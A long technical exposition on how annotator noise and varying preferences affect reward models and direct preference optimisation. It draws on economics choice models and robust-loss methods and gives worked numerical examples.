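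Kallus proposes to estimate the link from the same data as the policy. This is possible because utility differences add up, which limits how far a change in the link can compensate for stretching the utilities. Suppose annotators choose A over B 56 per cent of the time, B over C 56 per cent, and A over C 94 per cent. The same split must come from the same difference in utility, so the step from A to B equals the step from B to C, and the difference that produces the 94 per cent split is twice the one that produces the 56 per cent split. With enough overlapping comparisons, only stretching all utilities by the same factor leaves the sums intact. Kallus proves that the utilities are then determined up to that factor and a constant for each prompt. The proof needs at least three possible responses and a rich supply of pairs among them.

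Like direct preference optimisation, the method measures the reward gap by the difference in log(π / π_ref) between the two responses. Choices depend on the prompt and the two responses only through this number, called an *index*, which an unknown link turns into a probability. Econometricians have studied such single-index models since the 1980s, usually to estimate the coefficients of a utility function, whereas Kallus aims only to learn the policy.

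The most successful version in the simulations starts with a candidate policy and calculates the index of every comparison. It estimates the link at each value of the index from how often A won in comparisons with similar values, leaving out the comparison in question. It then uses this estimate in place of σ in the cross-entropy loss, adjusts the policy to reduce the loss, and repeats the process. A second version instead fits the best non-decreasing curve for each candidate policy.

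Kallus trained each method on 1,000 simulated comparisons and repeated the experiment 1,000 times. All the methods did well when the true link was logistic. Direct preference optimisation got steadily worse as s grew, while the version with the locally estimated link did best at every value of s. The reward was known in these simulations, so they are good evidence that a wrong link harms the policy. However, s = 1.5 departs much further from the logistic curve than normally distributed errors would.

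Kallus also handles the unknown noise scale differently. The developer limits how far the policy may move from the reference on average, instead of fixing β, and the method chooses the adjustment strength that uses up that limit. If annotators' errors double in size on every prompt, the fitted gaps halve, the method scales them back up, and the policy stays the same.

This does not help with the pension question. Kallus assumes a single link for all prompts, with errors that do not depend on the prompt or the responses. In the example, a difference of 2 produces an 88 per cent split on one prompt and a 62 per cent split on the other, and no single function of the difference can produce both. The limit on divergence is also an average over prompts, so the shift in log-odds towards the good answer remains four times as large for the notice period as for the pension. A method that covered both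 problems would have to estimate a link and a prompt-dependent scale together, which would be even harder with data that usually contain one pair per prompt.

### When more caution predicts more gambling

Economists usually calculate utilities from a formula with a parameter for each person, such as risk aversion, rather than giving every option its own free score. They then add the random error to the result. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *Monotone Stochastic Choice Models*, showed that this procedure can produce absurd predictions.

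In their opening example, a person can take $5 for certain or a gamble that pays $60 with probability 0.1 and $1 otherwise. The utility of m dollars is

m^(1 − ω) / (1 − ω), or ln m if ω = 1,

where a higher ω means greater aversion to risk. The utility of the gamble is the average over its two outcomes. People with ω below about 0.19 prefer the gamble and everyone else prefers the $5, so the chance of gambling ought to fall as ω rises. The table shows the probabilities for logistic errors of scale 1, first with the error added to the difference in utility and then with the error added to ω itself.

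| Risk aversion ω | Utility of $5 minus utility of gamble | Chance of gambling, error in utility | Chance of gambling, error in ω |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.90 | 87% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 1.12 | 25% | 42% |
| 0.75 | 1.27 | 22% | 36% |
| 1 | 1.20 | 23% | 31% |
| 2 | 0.70 | 33% | 14% |
| 5 | 0.22 | 44% | 1% |

When the error is in utility, the chance of gambling falls until ω reaches about 0.75 and then rises back towards one half. The rise comes from the formula for utility. At ω = 2, the utility of m dollars is −1/m, which gives −0.20 for the $5 and −0.90 for the gamble. At ω = 5, the two utilities are −0.0004 and −0.225. Both utilities shrink towards zero as ω rises, while the errors stay the same size, so the most cautious people appear to choose almost at random.

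An economist who estimates ω from choices then has two problems. First, the choices may not identify ω, because a person who gambles about a quarter of the time could have an ω of 0.5 or 1.15. Second, the estimates have a ceiling. A person who always takes the $5 gets an estimate of about 0.75, the value that makes that choice most probable. Scaling up all the payoffs makes matters worse, because it moves the turning point down from 0.75 towards 0.19, the level at which people are indifferent.

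Apesteguia and Ballester prove that the problem affects every pair of gambles in which people with low ω prefer one and people with high ω prefer the other, both for this utility formula and for the other one economists commonly use. Replacing the logistic curve with an estimated link function would not solve it, because under any link the chance of choosing an option rises and falls with its utility advantage, and here that advantage reverses direction as ω increases. In general, the choice probabilities always move in one direction as the parameter increases if and only if the difference in utility between the two options does.

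Their alternative, the random-parameter model, adds the error to ω, so the person chooses as someone with risk aversion ω + ε would. This is a version of the random-preference account. As ω rises, the gamble is better at fewer values of ε, so the chance of choosing it can only fall.

Apesteguia and Ballester tested how much the choice of model matters by fitting both models, with trembles allowed, to 7,928 choices between gambles that 253 Danish adults made in an earlier study by other economists. The estimate of ω was 0.66 with the error in utility and 0.75 with the error in the parameter. For the most risk-averse fifth of the participants, the estimates were 1.47 and 1.87. Both differences were statistically significant. For impatience, the two models gave nearly identical discount rates of 27 and 26 per cent a year. The theory predicts this, because for the payments in that part of the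 study the probabilities reverse direction only at discount rates above 400 per cent.

In the model with the error in utility, estimated precision, the inverse of the noise scale, was 0.275 for all participants and 129 for the most risk-averse fifth. Precision was so much higher for this group because their utilities were tiny numbers, so the fitted errors had to be tiny too, not because they were 470 times as careful. When Apesteguia and Ballester held precision at its value for the whole sample, the estimate of ω for this group dropped from 1.47 to 0.71. In the random-parameter model, precision barely changed.

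### In defence of errors in utility

Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, accept that the standard model fails on examples like the $5 gamble. They object to requiring the chance of a safer choice to rise with risk aversion for every pair that Apesteguia and Ballester consider. In their counterexample, both gambles pay 4 with probability one third. Otherwise, the safer one pays 10, and the riskier one pays 9 or 12 with equal chances. Moderately risk-averse people prefer the safer gamble. Extremely risk-averse people care almost only about the worst outcome, which is 4 either way, so they hardly mind which gamble they get. A model in which they choose almost at random may describe them correctly.

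To decide which pairs should pass the test, Keffert and Schweizer measure strength of preference in money. Their *compensating premium* is the amount that, added to every outcome of the worse gamble, makes it as good as the better one. They require the chance of a safer choice to rise with risk aversion only when the premium does. The $5 example still counts under this rule, because the premium rises from about $1.60 at ω = 0.5 to $2.31 at 0.75 and $3.54 at 2, and approaches $4 for extremely cautious people. So the preference for the safe $5 keeps growing stronger in money terms, while the standard model predicts more and more gambling.

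Keffert and Schweizer then keep the Fechnerian idea but add the error to the premium, so the model passes their test by construction. A more familiar approach adds the error to each gamble's certainty equivalent (the sure sum a person would value equally). In general, this approach passes only with a utility formula in which aversion to a given risk does not depend on how much money a person already has. With the formula in the table above, it fails even on ordinary pairs. For example, in a choice between equal chances of 4,500 and 50 and equal chances of 2,500 and 1,000, the predicted chance of choosing the safer gamble starts to fall once ω exceeds 1.67.

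They also reanalysed the Danish data with five models, estimating a separate ω for each participant. When all participants shared the same noise scale and tremble probability, the standard model compressed every estimate of ω into the range from −1 to 1. When each participant had their own values for both, its estimates largely agreed with those of the other four models, including the random-parameter model. Sharing the values made little difference in those four models. Keffert and Schweizer conclude that economists should not combine errors in expected utility with a common noise scale, but that other models with errors in value remain usable.

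Their results also weaken the original evidence of bias. When Keffert and Schweizer estimated a single ω for all participants, the model with errors in the premium gave 0.87, the random-parameter model 0.75 and the standard model 0.66. The first two models both behave properly on every pair in this dataset, yet their estimates differ by more than those of the random-parameter and standard models. The Danish comparison therefore shows that the estimate depends on where the model places the error, but it doesn't show which estimate is right. The theoretical objection to the standard model does not depend on these data, and both sides accept it.

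The dispute comes from the same confusion as in the pension example. Multiplying a person's utilities by a positive number doesn't change which options that person prefers, but it does change how often an error of fixed size reverses the choice. The usual formulas for risk aversion happen to multiply cautious people's utilities by very small numbers. A model that uses the same noise scale for everyone therefore predicts that cautious people choose more randomly, only because of how the formulas are written.

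An ordinary reward model avoids this problem because it scores each response freely and has no parameter for the annotator's character. To represent differences between annotators, a developer might add one, such as a weight for caution. If the weight multiplies a safety score, the difference in utility between two responses changes linearly with the weight, and the model passes Apesteguia and Ballester's test. If the parameter changes the curvature of the utilities, as risk aversion does, the developer would probably need a separate noise scale for each annotator.

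Estimating a separate model for each person takes a lot of data. Wilcox, in *Predicting Risky Choices Out-of-Context*, simulated people whose preferences never changed and estimated each person's model from 100 choices. The true choice probabilities would have explained 60 to 70 per cent of the differences between people in how often they chose the safer option in 50 new decisions. The estimated probabilities typically explained barely 10 per cent, even though the model was correct.

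## When annotators slip: the trembling-hand account

A slip, such as hitting the wrong button or answering without reading, is just as likely when one response is far better as when the two are nearly equal. Misjudgements, by contrast, are more common when the two are close in value.

### A constant chance of error

Let w be the tremble rate, the chance that an annotator answers at random. Half of these random answers happen to be right, so

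P(preferred response chosen) = 1 − w/2,

however large or small the difference in utility. With w = 0.1, annotators pick the better response 95 per cent of the time, whether it corrects a dangerous drug dose or a misplaced comma. The model holds w constant, although people in experiments tremble less as they gain experience.

Harless and Camerer (1994), in *The Predictive Utility of Generalized Expected Utility Theories*, used this model and 23 data sets to test theories of how people choose between gambles. For certain pairs of questions, expected utility theory implies that anyone who takes the safer gamble in the first also takes the safer one in the second. Most earlier tests simply counted the people who broke this rule, but a constant error rate also predicts that the two ways of breaking it will be equally common. Someone who prefers the safer gamble both times will answer "safe, risky"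 just as often as "risky, safe", because each takes one slip, and the same is true of someone who prefers the riskier gamble both times. If one of these patterns is much more common than the other, slips cannot explain the difference and the theory is probably wrong.

Carbone and Hey (1999), in *Which Error Story is Best?*, compared this model with normally distributed errors in utility. They used the answers of 80 people to 100 questions, which each person had faced on two occasions, and fitted nine theories of choice to each person separately. If a theory gets n of a person's N answers wrong, the best estimate of the error rate is n/N, and the log-likelihood is

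n · ln(n/N) + (N − n) · ln(1 − n/N).

This depends only on n. Any two utility functions that rank the options in the same order count the same choices as mistakes, so they fit the data equally well, even if one makes the best option slightly better than the rest and the other makes it a thousand times better. Data of this kind therefore show only the order of a person's preferences, not their strength.

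Neither model of error fitted everyone best. Carbone and Hey list the rankings for four people as examples. For two of them, all nine theories fitted better with a constant error rate than any theory did with normally distributed errors. For another, eight of the nine best-fitting models had normally distributed errors. A pool of annotators may well contain both kinds of people.

### Equal gaps from unequal utilities

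Suppose annotators compare three answers about the dose of a painkiller. A and B are both correct, but A is slightly better worded. C recommends a dangerous amount. The true utility gap is 0.1 between A and B and 10 between B and C. Annotators compare every pair equally often, and with w = 0.1 the better answer in each pair wins 95 per cent of the time.

A Bradley-Terry fit must reproduce the average win rates, which are 95 per cent for A, 50 for B and 5 for C. By symmetry, the gap from A to B equals the gap from B to C. This common gap d satisfies σ(d) + σ(2d) = 1.9, so d is about 2.31. The fitted model predicts that annotators choose the better of two neighbours 91 per cent of the time and choose A over C 99 per cent of the time. The gaps and predictions would be the same if C were only slightly worse than B, or if A were much better than both.

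With β = 1 and a reference policy that gives the three answers equally often, a policy trained on the fitted rewards gives A 90 per cent of the time, B 9 per cent and the dangerous C almost 1 per cent. A policy trained on the true utilities would give A and B about equally often and C about once in 46,000 answers. Rewards fitted to the slips therefore penalise clumsy wording too much and the dangerous dose far too little.

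The spacing also depends on which comparisons the developer happens to collect, even though annotators behave the same way throughout.

| Comparisons in the data | Fitted gap, A to B | Fitted gap, B to C |
|---|---|---|
| All three pairs equally often | 2.31 | 2.31 |
| A with B ten times as often as each other pair | 2.86 | 2.27 |
| Only A with B and B with C | 2.94 | 2.94 |
| Only A with B and A with C | 2.94 | 0 |

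In the last row, B and C each lose to A 95 per cent of the time, so the formula gives them the same score.

With four answers, even the order can come out wrong. Suppose the true order is A, B, C, D, and annotators compare only A with B, A with D, and C with D. The fit puts B and D each 2.94 below A, and C 2.94 above D. C therefore ends up level with A and 2.94 above B, although B is better. These comparisons don't show whether B or C is better, but Bradley-Terry ranks them anyway because it treats B's loss to A and C's win over D as measures of distance.

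### Slips on top of misjudgements

Pure trembling is hard to believe, since annotators surely find some pairs more difficult than others. A more plausible model adds slips to Fechnerian errors, as Loomes and colleagues recommended. Annotators answer at random with probability w and otherwise follow the Bradley-Terry formula:

P(A chosen over B) = w/2 + (1 − w) · σ(gap).

For w = 0.1 the formula gives these values.

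| True gap | Choice probability | Log-odds in the data |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.61 | 0.45 |
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 1.68 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 2.65 |
| 8 | 0.95 | 2.94 |

Small gaps are multiplied by about 1 − w, which shrinks them by about a tenth here. Large gaps shrink more, because the estimated gap cannot exceed ln((2 − w)/w), which is 2.94 here. Lowering β cannot correct this, because it stretches all gaps by the same factor. At β = 1, when the true gap is 4, training multiplies the odds of the better response by 14 instead of the correct 55. When the true gap is 1, it multiplies them by 2.4 instead of 2.7. The error is therefore largest for pairs in which one response is much worse, which are presumably the pairs a developer cares about most.

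If w is known, the distortion is easy to undo for a single pair:

gap = ln((P − w/2) / (1 − w/2 − P)).

### Building slips into the loss

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, made this correction in the work that brought the Bradley-Terry formula into deep reinforcement learning. Their contractors watched pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of simulated robots and Atari games, and took three to five seconds to pick the better clip. Instead of using the formula directly, the researchers assumed "a 10% chance that the human responds uniformly at random". They argued that people's chance of error does not fall to zero even when the difference in reward becomes extreme. This is the mixed model with w = 0.1, and the loss for a comparison becomes

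−log(0.05 + 0.9 · σ(d)),

where d is the score of the chosen clip minus that of the rejected one.

The change matters most when an answer contradicts the model. If the chosen clip scores 10 points lower, the ordinary loss is 10, while the corrected loss can never exceed 3.0. The rate at which the loss falls as d increases determines how strongly an answer moves the scores. In the ordinary loss, this rate approaches its maximum of 1 as the contradiction grows. In the corrected loss, it peaks at 0.63 when d is about −1.5 and drops to 0.24 at d = −4, because the model treats an extreme contradiction as a slip and gives it little weight.

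Researchers who work on language models usually describe slips as flipped labels. The annotator forms a judgement, and with probability f the record shows the opposite. This is the same model with f = w/2, so 10 per cent random answers amount to a flip rate of 5 per cent. Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, compare three losses for such data. With ℓ(d) = −log σ(d) for the ordinary loss, they are

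- exact likelihood: −log((1 − f) · σ(d) + f · σ(−d))
- label smoothing: (1 − f) · ℓ(d) + f · ℓ(−d)
- unbiased loss: ((1 − f) · ℓ(d) − f · ℓ(−d)) / (1 − 2f).

The exact likelihood is the 2017 correction with f in place of 0.05. Label smoothing, which Eric Mitchell proposed for direct preference optimisation in 2023, trains the model as if the chosen response was better with probability 1 − f instead of 1. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues show that the smoothed loss is an upper bound on the exact loss, but its minimum is at a different point. They propose the unbiased loss, whose average over random flips equals the ordinary loss on the unflipped labels.

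The next table shows the gap each loss recovers, given unlimited data on a pair and f = 0.05. In the last two columns, the developer makes the same correction even though annotators never slip.

| Loss | True gap 1, slips | True gap 4, slips | True gap 1, no slips | True gap 4, no slips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.89 | 2.65 | 1 | 4 |
| Label smoothing | 0.79 | 2.10 | 0.89 | 2.65 |
| Exact likelihood or unbiased loss | 1 | 4 | 1.13 | no finite gap |

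Label smoothing moves the gaps in the wrong direction, because it adds artificial flips to data that already contain real ones. It is still useful because most pairs have a single label, and fitting that label alone would widen the gap without limit. Smoothing stops the widening once the model gives the chosen response a probability of 1 − f. The unbiased loss has no such stopping point. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues show that the size of its gradient exceeds that of the ordinary loss by f/(1 − 2f), or 0.056 here, however certain the model already is.

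They tested the losses on a language model that writes film reviews, with a sentiment classifier as the annotator. The classifier always preferred the more positive review, but they flipped 40 per cent of its labels, which made it a pure trembling-hand annotator with w = 0.8. After 1,000 steps of direct preference optimisation, the average reward was 0.88 with the ordinary loss, 0.83 with label smoothing and 0.99 with the unbiased loss, the same as with clean labels. When they trained a separate reward model first, the figures were 0.78, 0.87 and 0.94, so label smoothing improved on the ordinary loss only in this second setting.

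A harder test gave weaker results. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, flipped 10, 20 or 30 per cent of the labels in 19,852 comparisons of general-purpose answers and trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters. They compared each policy with one trained on the original labels, so a win rate of 50 per cent would mean the flips did no harm. The average win rate was 40.7 per cent with the ordinary loss, 36.8 with label smoothing and 45.3 with the unbiased loss, although the last two methods used the true flip rate. A lack of data may explain part of the remaining shortfall. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues' analysis implies that flips multiply the number of comparisons needed by roughly 1/(1 − 2f)², where f is the flip rate. This factor is 1.2 at a flip rate of 5 per cent and more than 6 at 30 per cent.

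The exact likelihood has since returned under another name. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, derive the loss

−log((e^d + a) / (e^d + 1)), with a = f/(1 − f),

for reward models, and a matching version for direct preference optimisation. It differs from the 2017 loss only by the constant log(1 − f), which has no effect on training. In their tests a reward model picked the best of 20 responses, and GPT-5 compared the pick with the language model's default answer. Averaged over two datasets and three levels of added flips, reward models built on a Llama model with 3 billion parameters won 79.4 per cent of the time with this loss, 75.5 with the ordinary loss and 75.7 with either of the other corrections. Picking the best of 20 uses only the order of the scores. The improvement therefore came from better ordering and not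 from restored spacing, probably because extreme contradictions pull less on the scores.

In all these experiments the researchers flipped labels themselves, so the results are good evidence about what the corrections do when labels contain slips, but little evidence about how often annotators slip.

### Choosing a tremble rate

Christiano and colleagues assumed their 10 per cent figure. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues treat the flip rate as known in their proofs but tune it by cross-validation in practice. Wang and colleagues also tune it, because nobody can observe the true rate. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests that flip rates between 0.05 and 0.2 cover most real data, equivalent to annotators answering at random 10 to 40 per cent of the time.

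Small errors in the assumed tremble rate, w, matter a great deal near the ceiling. Suppose w is 0.1 and the true gap is 4. A developer who assumes 0.08 recovers a gap of 3.5, and one who assumes 0.12 recovers 4.9. For a true gap of 1, both estimates would be within 3 per cent of the true value. Luo and colleagues similarly note that in their own method, which also allows for flips, only close calls identify the scale of the rewards. Lopsided pairs all produce nearly the same split, so they help to estimate the tremble rate but not the size of the gap.

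Wang and colleagues argue that it is safe to assume too high a flip rate. Their proof assumes, as the pure trembling-hand account does, that the true preference probability is 1 for every pair. The ideal gap is then infinite, so overcorrecting cannot make it larger. But if annotators also misjudge value, overcorrecting inflates the gaps, as the last two columns of the table of losses show. Luo and colleagues measured this harm in simulations without flips. The error in the estimated preferences, relative to their true size, was 0.16 with the ordinary loss, 0.31 with a version of the exact likelihood and 0.45 with the unbiased loss.

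With many labels per pair, a developer could estimate the tremble rate from how often annotators get the most lopsided comparisons wrong. With one label per pair, the developer usually can't tell which labels are slips. Luo and colleagues prove that if a label is equally likely to be flipped or not, the best possible test for a flip misclassifies the label with probability 1/(1 + e^|gap|), even when the true gap is known. That is 27 per cent for a gap of 1 and 1.8 per cent for a gap of 4. A developer could be confident of finding every flip among 20,000 comparisons only if the gaps were around ln 20,000, or 9.9.

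Their method tries to find the clearer cases anyway. It gives each comparison a reliability weight: 1 for a trusted label, 0.5 for one training should ignore and 0 for one it should reverse. After an ordinary first fit, it lowers the weights of the labels the model most strongly contradicts, then refits. The resulting policies beat the one trained on the original labels 54 per cent of the time on average. But the weights flagged only about 30 per cent of the flips, and at least half of the flagged labels were correct.

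Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025) drop the constant error rate in *When Human Preferences Flip* because they consider it unfounded to assume that errors are independent of the content. They estimate a flip probability for each comparison from the lengths of the responses, how predictable the text is, and the reward gap. This is more realistic, but it makes the two accounts harder to distinguish. If flips can depend on the gap in any way, a logistic curve plus flips can reproduce any choice curve flatter than the logistic one, so we cannot tell from choices alone whether annotators slipped or misjudged.

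Slips can also favour one side. *Metadata-Free Meta-Reweighted Direct Preference Optimization under Noisy Preference Labels* (2026) allows different flip rates in the two directions. If inattentive annotators turn 10 per cent of choices for the shorter answer into choices for the longer one, and never the reverse, two equally good answers split 55/45 in favour of the longer one, which then scores 0.2 higher. A correction that assumes a single flip rate would slightly widen this gap.

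### If the minority meant it

All these methods treat the less common answer as at least partly a mistake. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* groups disagreement between annotators with errors and flipped labels, and corrects for all of them with one flip rate. *ROPO* (2024), another robust training method, cites studies that put incorrect or ambiguous preferences at 20 to 40 per cent of the data. Slips can hardly explain the top of that range. If annotators flipped 40 per cent of their labels, they would change at least 48 per cent of their answers when they saw the same pairs again, but the returning participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* changed 32 per cent.

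Suppose 70 per cent of annotators firmly prefer the thorough mortgage answer, 30 per cent firmly prefer the concise one, and nobody slips. For each assumed flip rate, the table shows the fitted gap and how often the trained policy gives the concise answer, with β = 1 and a reference policy that gives both answers equally often.

| Assumed flip rate | Gap, exact or unbiased loss | Concise answers | Gap, label smoothing | Concise answers |
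|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 30% | 0.85 | 30% |
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 25% | 0.66 | 34% |
| 0.2 | 1.61 | 17% | 0.49 | 38% |
| 0.3 | no finite gap | 0% | 0.32 | 42% |

The exact and unbiased losses remove more of the minority's preference as the assumed flip rate rises, and all of it once that rate reaches the minority's share. Label smoothing errs in the other direction, making the majority look less decided than it is. The 2017 correction, with a flip rate of 0.05, would reduce the concise answers' share only from 30 to 28 per cent.

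Methods that judge each comparison separately can go further and reverse a choice. A firm minority choice contradicts the fitted model just as a slip does, and the contradiction grows with the size of the majority. Luo and colleagues' method counts such a choice as a vote for the other response when its weight is below one half, and Xu and colleagues' method does so when the estimated flip probability exceeds one half. This corrects the label if the choice was a slip, but if the annotator meant it, training counts their vote for the answer they rejected.

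## When preferences themselves vary: the random-preference account

If annotators want different things at different times, none of their answers is a mistake, and a reward model has no fixed utility function to recover. Training still gives each response a single score, which reflects how often annotators preferred it to the alternatives when asked, not how much it benefited them on average.

### A new preference for each choice

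Becker, DeGroot and Marschak's original model, in *Stochastic Models of Choice Behavior*, covered people who maximise expected utility. Loomes and Sugden (1995), in *Incorporating a stochastic element into decision theories*, extended it to other theories of choice. In the formal version that Braga gives in *Is Preference Reversal Just Stochastic Variation?*, a person has a collection of possible rankings of the options and a probability for each ranking. Before every choice, the person draws one ranking at random and takes whichever option it places highest, tossing a coin if two options tie. So

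P(A chosen over B) = f(A above B) + ½ · f(A level with B),

where f is the total probability of the rankings that fit the description. A theory of choice enters the model only by ruling some rankings out. If every possible ranking places more money above less, for instance, nobody ever takes the smaller of two sums.

For the two mortgage answers, a 70/30 split means that the rankings that place the thorough answer above the concise one have a total probability of 0.7. Unlike under the Fechnerian account, the split does not indicate how much better either answer is. The annotator would make the same choices if they preferred the thorough answer slightly on seven occasions and the concise one strongly on the other three, or the thorough one strongly on the seven and the concise one slightly on the three.

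The model is testable. Gul and Pesendorfer (2006) worked out in *Random Expected Utility* which patterns of choice between lotteries it allows. One condition is that adding lotteries to a menu never makes people more likely to choose one that was already there.

The evidence from gambles is mixed. In *A microeconometric test of alternative stochastic theories of risky choice*, Loomes, Moffatt and Sugden (2002) fitted all three accounts to the choices of two groups of 46 people, who each faced 90 pairs of gambles. Random preferences with an added tremble fitted best. Braga tried to use the model to explain why people choose the safer of two gambles but put a higher price on the riskier one much more often than they do the opposite. Random preferences can produce this pattern, but only with distributions that Braga found hard to justify. Those distributions also could not explain why, in some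 experiments, the pattern and its opposite became equally common after practice and feedback.

### A score made of ranks

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) examines what a reward model learns from such choices. It defines *hidden context* as anything that affects an annotator's choice but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's mood or identity, the day of the week, or the instructions for that batch of work. Each hidden state s has its own utility function u_s, and the reward model is trained only on information about the share of states in which one response has higher utility than another.

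When choices depend on hidden context, a Bradley-Terry fit still provably ranks responses by their *Borda count*, the average win rate against the alternatives in the comparison set. The fit matches these win rates, and a response's predicted win rate rises with its score, so a response that won more often must get a higher score.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also rewrite the Borda count in a way that shows what it means when preferences vary. In any single state, the share of alternatives that a response beats is its percentile rank in that state. Averaging over states gives

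Borda count of y = average over states s of the percentile rank of y under u_s.

The fitted reward therefore reflects a response's average rank across the annotators' states. Being much better than another response raises the reward no more than being slightly better, unless other alternatives rank between the two.

The next table gives their example of how this can go wrong, with the utility of three responses on different occasions.

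| | 60% of occasions | 30% of occasions | 10% of occasions | Average utility | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 60% |
| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 65% |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 25% |

A has more than twice B's average utility and wins 60 per cent of their direct comparisons. But B beats C more reliably than A does, so a Bradley-Terry fit puts B about 0.15 above A. Without C, the fit would have put A 0.41 above B. Annotators feel the same about A and B in both cases, but the two options' percentile ranks change because a percentile is relative to a set of alternatives.

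The result also depends on how often each response is sampled. In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) describe two equally common types of annotator. One type values three responses at 6, 1 and 4, and the other values them at 3, 9 and 4. Both types make logistic errors. When the third response makes up 2 per cent of the sampled responses and the other two are equally common, direct preference optimisation favours the second response. At 4 per cent, it favours the first. Such a small change is enough because the first two responses are almost tied, but the effect would persist even with unlimited data. The average utilities of those two responses, 4.5 and 5, do not depend on sampling.

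A third example from the same paper concerns the length of summaries. One third of users value long summaries at 4, medium ones at 1 and short ones at 0. Another third swap the values for long and short. The rest value medium summaries at 1 and the others at 0. Long and short summaries each have an average utility of 1.33, and medium ones have an average of 1. But if users make no errors, medium summaries beat each of the others two thirds of the time, so they get the highest reward.

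Halpern and colleagues describe the Borda count as favouring broad acceptability over strong support. It tends to pick a compromise that no group strongly objects to, which may be what a developer wants from a single model for everybody. The usual criticism is that it also favours bland responses over distinctive ones.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda counts and average utilities rank responses in the same order if the departures from average utility are independent across responses and follow the same distribution for each, except for some unusual distributions. This condition requires that no response be more divisive than another.

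### When the minority has more to lose

Suppose a developer is deciding whether an assistant should end its answers with a joke. For 70 per cent of users, a joke is worth 1 unit more than no joke, and for the other 30 per cent it is worth 3 units less. Adding a joke therefore changes average utility by 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 units, a slight loss.

In *The Sign Estimator*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025) analyse populations of this kind and assume that each user also makes logistic errors of scale 1. Users who like the joke then pick the answer with it 73 per cent of the time, and users who dislike it do so 5 per cent of the time. Overall, users choose the joke in 0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.047 = 52.6 per cent of comparisons. The reward for a joke is the log-odds of this share, +0.10, so training makes jokes more common.

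This example combines varying preferences with Fechnerian errors. On the pure random-preference account nobody errs, so users choose the joke exactly 70 per cent of the time and its reward rises to 0.85. The errors made the reward more accurate because people who care only a little err more often than people who care a lot, so the choices partly reflect strength of preference. The next table varies the loss to the 30 per cent.

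| Loss to the 30 per cent | Average utility of a joke | Reward, with logistic errors | Reward, without errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.85 |
| 3 | −0.2 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| 10 | −2.3 | 0.05 | 0.85 |
| 1,000 | −299.3 | 0.05 | 0.85 |

Even with errors, the reward never becomes negative, because the most the minority can do is reject the joke every time. When the loss is 3, the reward has the wrong sign if between 66 and 75 per cent of users like jokes, compared with 50 to 75 per cent without errors.

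Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a more serious case of the same kind. A company trains an assistant for college applicants on feedback from its customers, who mostly come from well-off families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, US aid for poorer students. The assistant learns to leave the grants out, which saves most users a little time but means some of the others miss information they need to afford college.

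### How much each person counts

Responses usually differ in many ways at once. Aouad and colleagues therefore also consider people whose utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, such as accuracy and humour. A person's weights form a vector θ, and the difference in features between the two responses is a vector x, so the difference in utility is x·θ. The reward model fits a single vector, θ̂, for everybody. Its first-order condition is

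E[σ(x·θ̂) x] = E[σ(x·θ) x],

where the left side is an average over pairs and the right side is an average over pairs and people.

If x follows a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, a result called Stein's lemma simplifies both sides. For a smooth function g,

E[g(x·θ) x] = E[g′(x·θ)] · Σθ.

This comes from integration by parts, because the normal density has the convenient property that its slope is −x times the density itself (when Σ is the identity matrix). Applying the lemma to both sides and cancelling Σ gives

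θ̂ ∝ average over people of E[σ′(x·θ)] · θ.

The fit weights each θ by the average of σ′(x·θ), whereas a plain average of people's preferences would weight every θ equally. σ′(x·θ) equals σ(x·θ) · (1 − σ(x·θ)), the variance of a yes-or-no choice, which is 0.25 for an even split and almost zero for a nearly certain choice. People with strong preferences choose predictably, so the fit gives their θ less weight.

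The table shows this for the case where Σ is the identity matrix. The last column is the weight times the length of θ, which is a person's total pull on the fitted vector.

| Length of θ (strength of preference) | Weight | Pull |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.207 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.115 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.039 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.004 | 0.40 |

People with extremely strong preferences still influence the fit, although Aouad and colleagues mistakenly conclude that it ignores them. As preferences get stronger, the weight shrinks towards zero, but the vector grows at the same rate, so the pull levels off at 1/√(2π), or about 0.40. Someone who cares 100 times as much as another person has about twice the pull. If people made no errors, everyone would have a pull of about 0.40, however weak or strong their preferences.

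The discount can distort a reward even without an aggrieved minority. Suppose half of users give accuracy a weight of 2 and humour a weight of −1, and the other half give accuracy 0 and humour 1. On average, accuracy has a weight of 1 and humour has a weight of 0. Because the first half have longer vectors, the fit weights their preferences by 0.141 and the second half's by 0.207. The fitted reward then values a unit of humour at 0.23 times a unit of accuracy.

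### Siding with the majority

Aouad and colleagues propose a different training loss, which they call the *sign estimator*. It counts only how often the annotator chose the lower-scoring response, regardless of the size of the score gap. With unlimited data, the loss is lowest for scores that agree with the majority on every pair, if such scores exist.

This helps if the majority prefers whichever response has the higher average utility. Let d be the average difference in utility between A and B, and let e be a random person's departure from this average. The share who choose A is

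g(d) = E[σ(d + e)].

Aouad and colleagues assume that tastes are symmetric, so that a departure of e is as likely as one of −e. When d is zero, as many people lean towards A as towards B, so g(0) is one half. Because g increases with d, more than half choose A if and only if d is positive. The assumption holds for the bell-shaped distributions of taste that economists most often use, and for the two groups with different views on accuracy and humour. In that population, the sign estimator would correctly give humour no weight.

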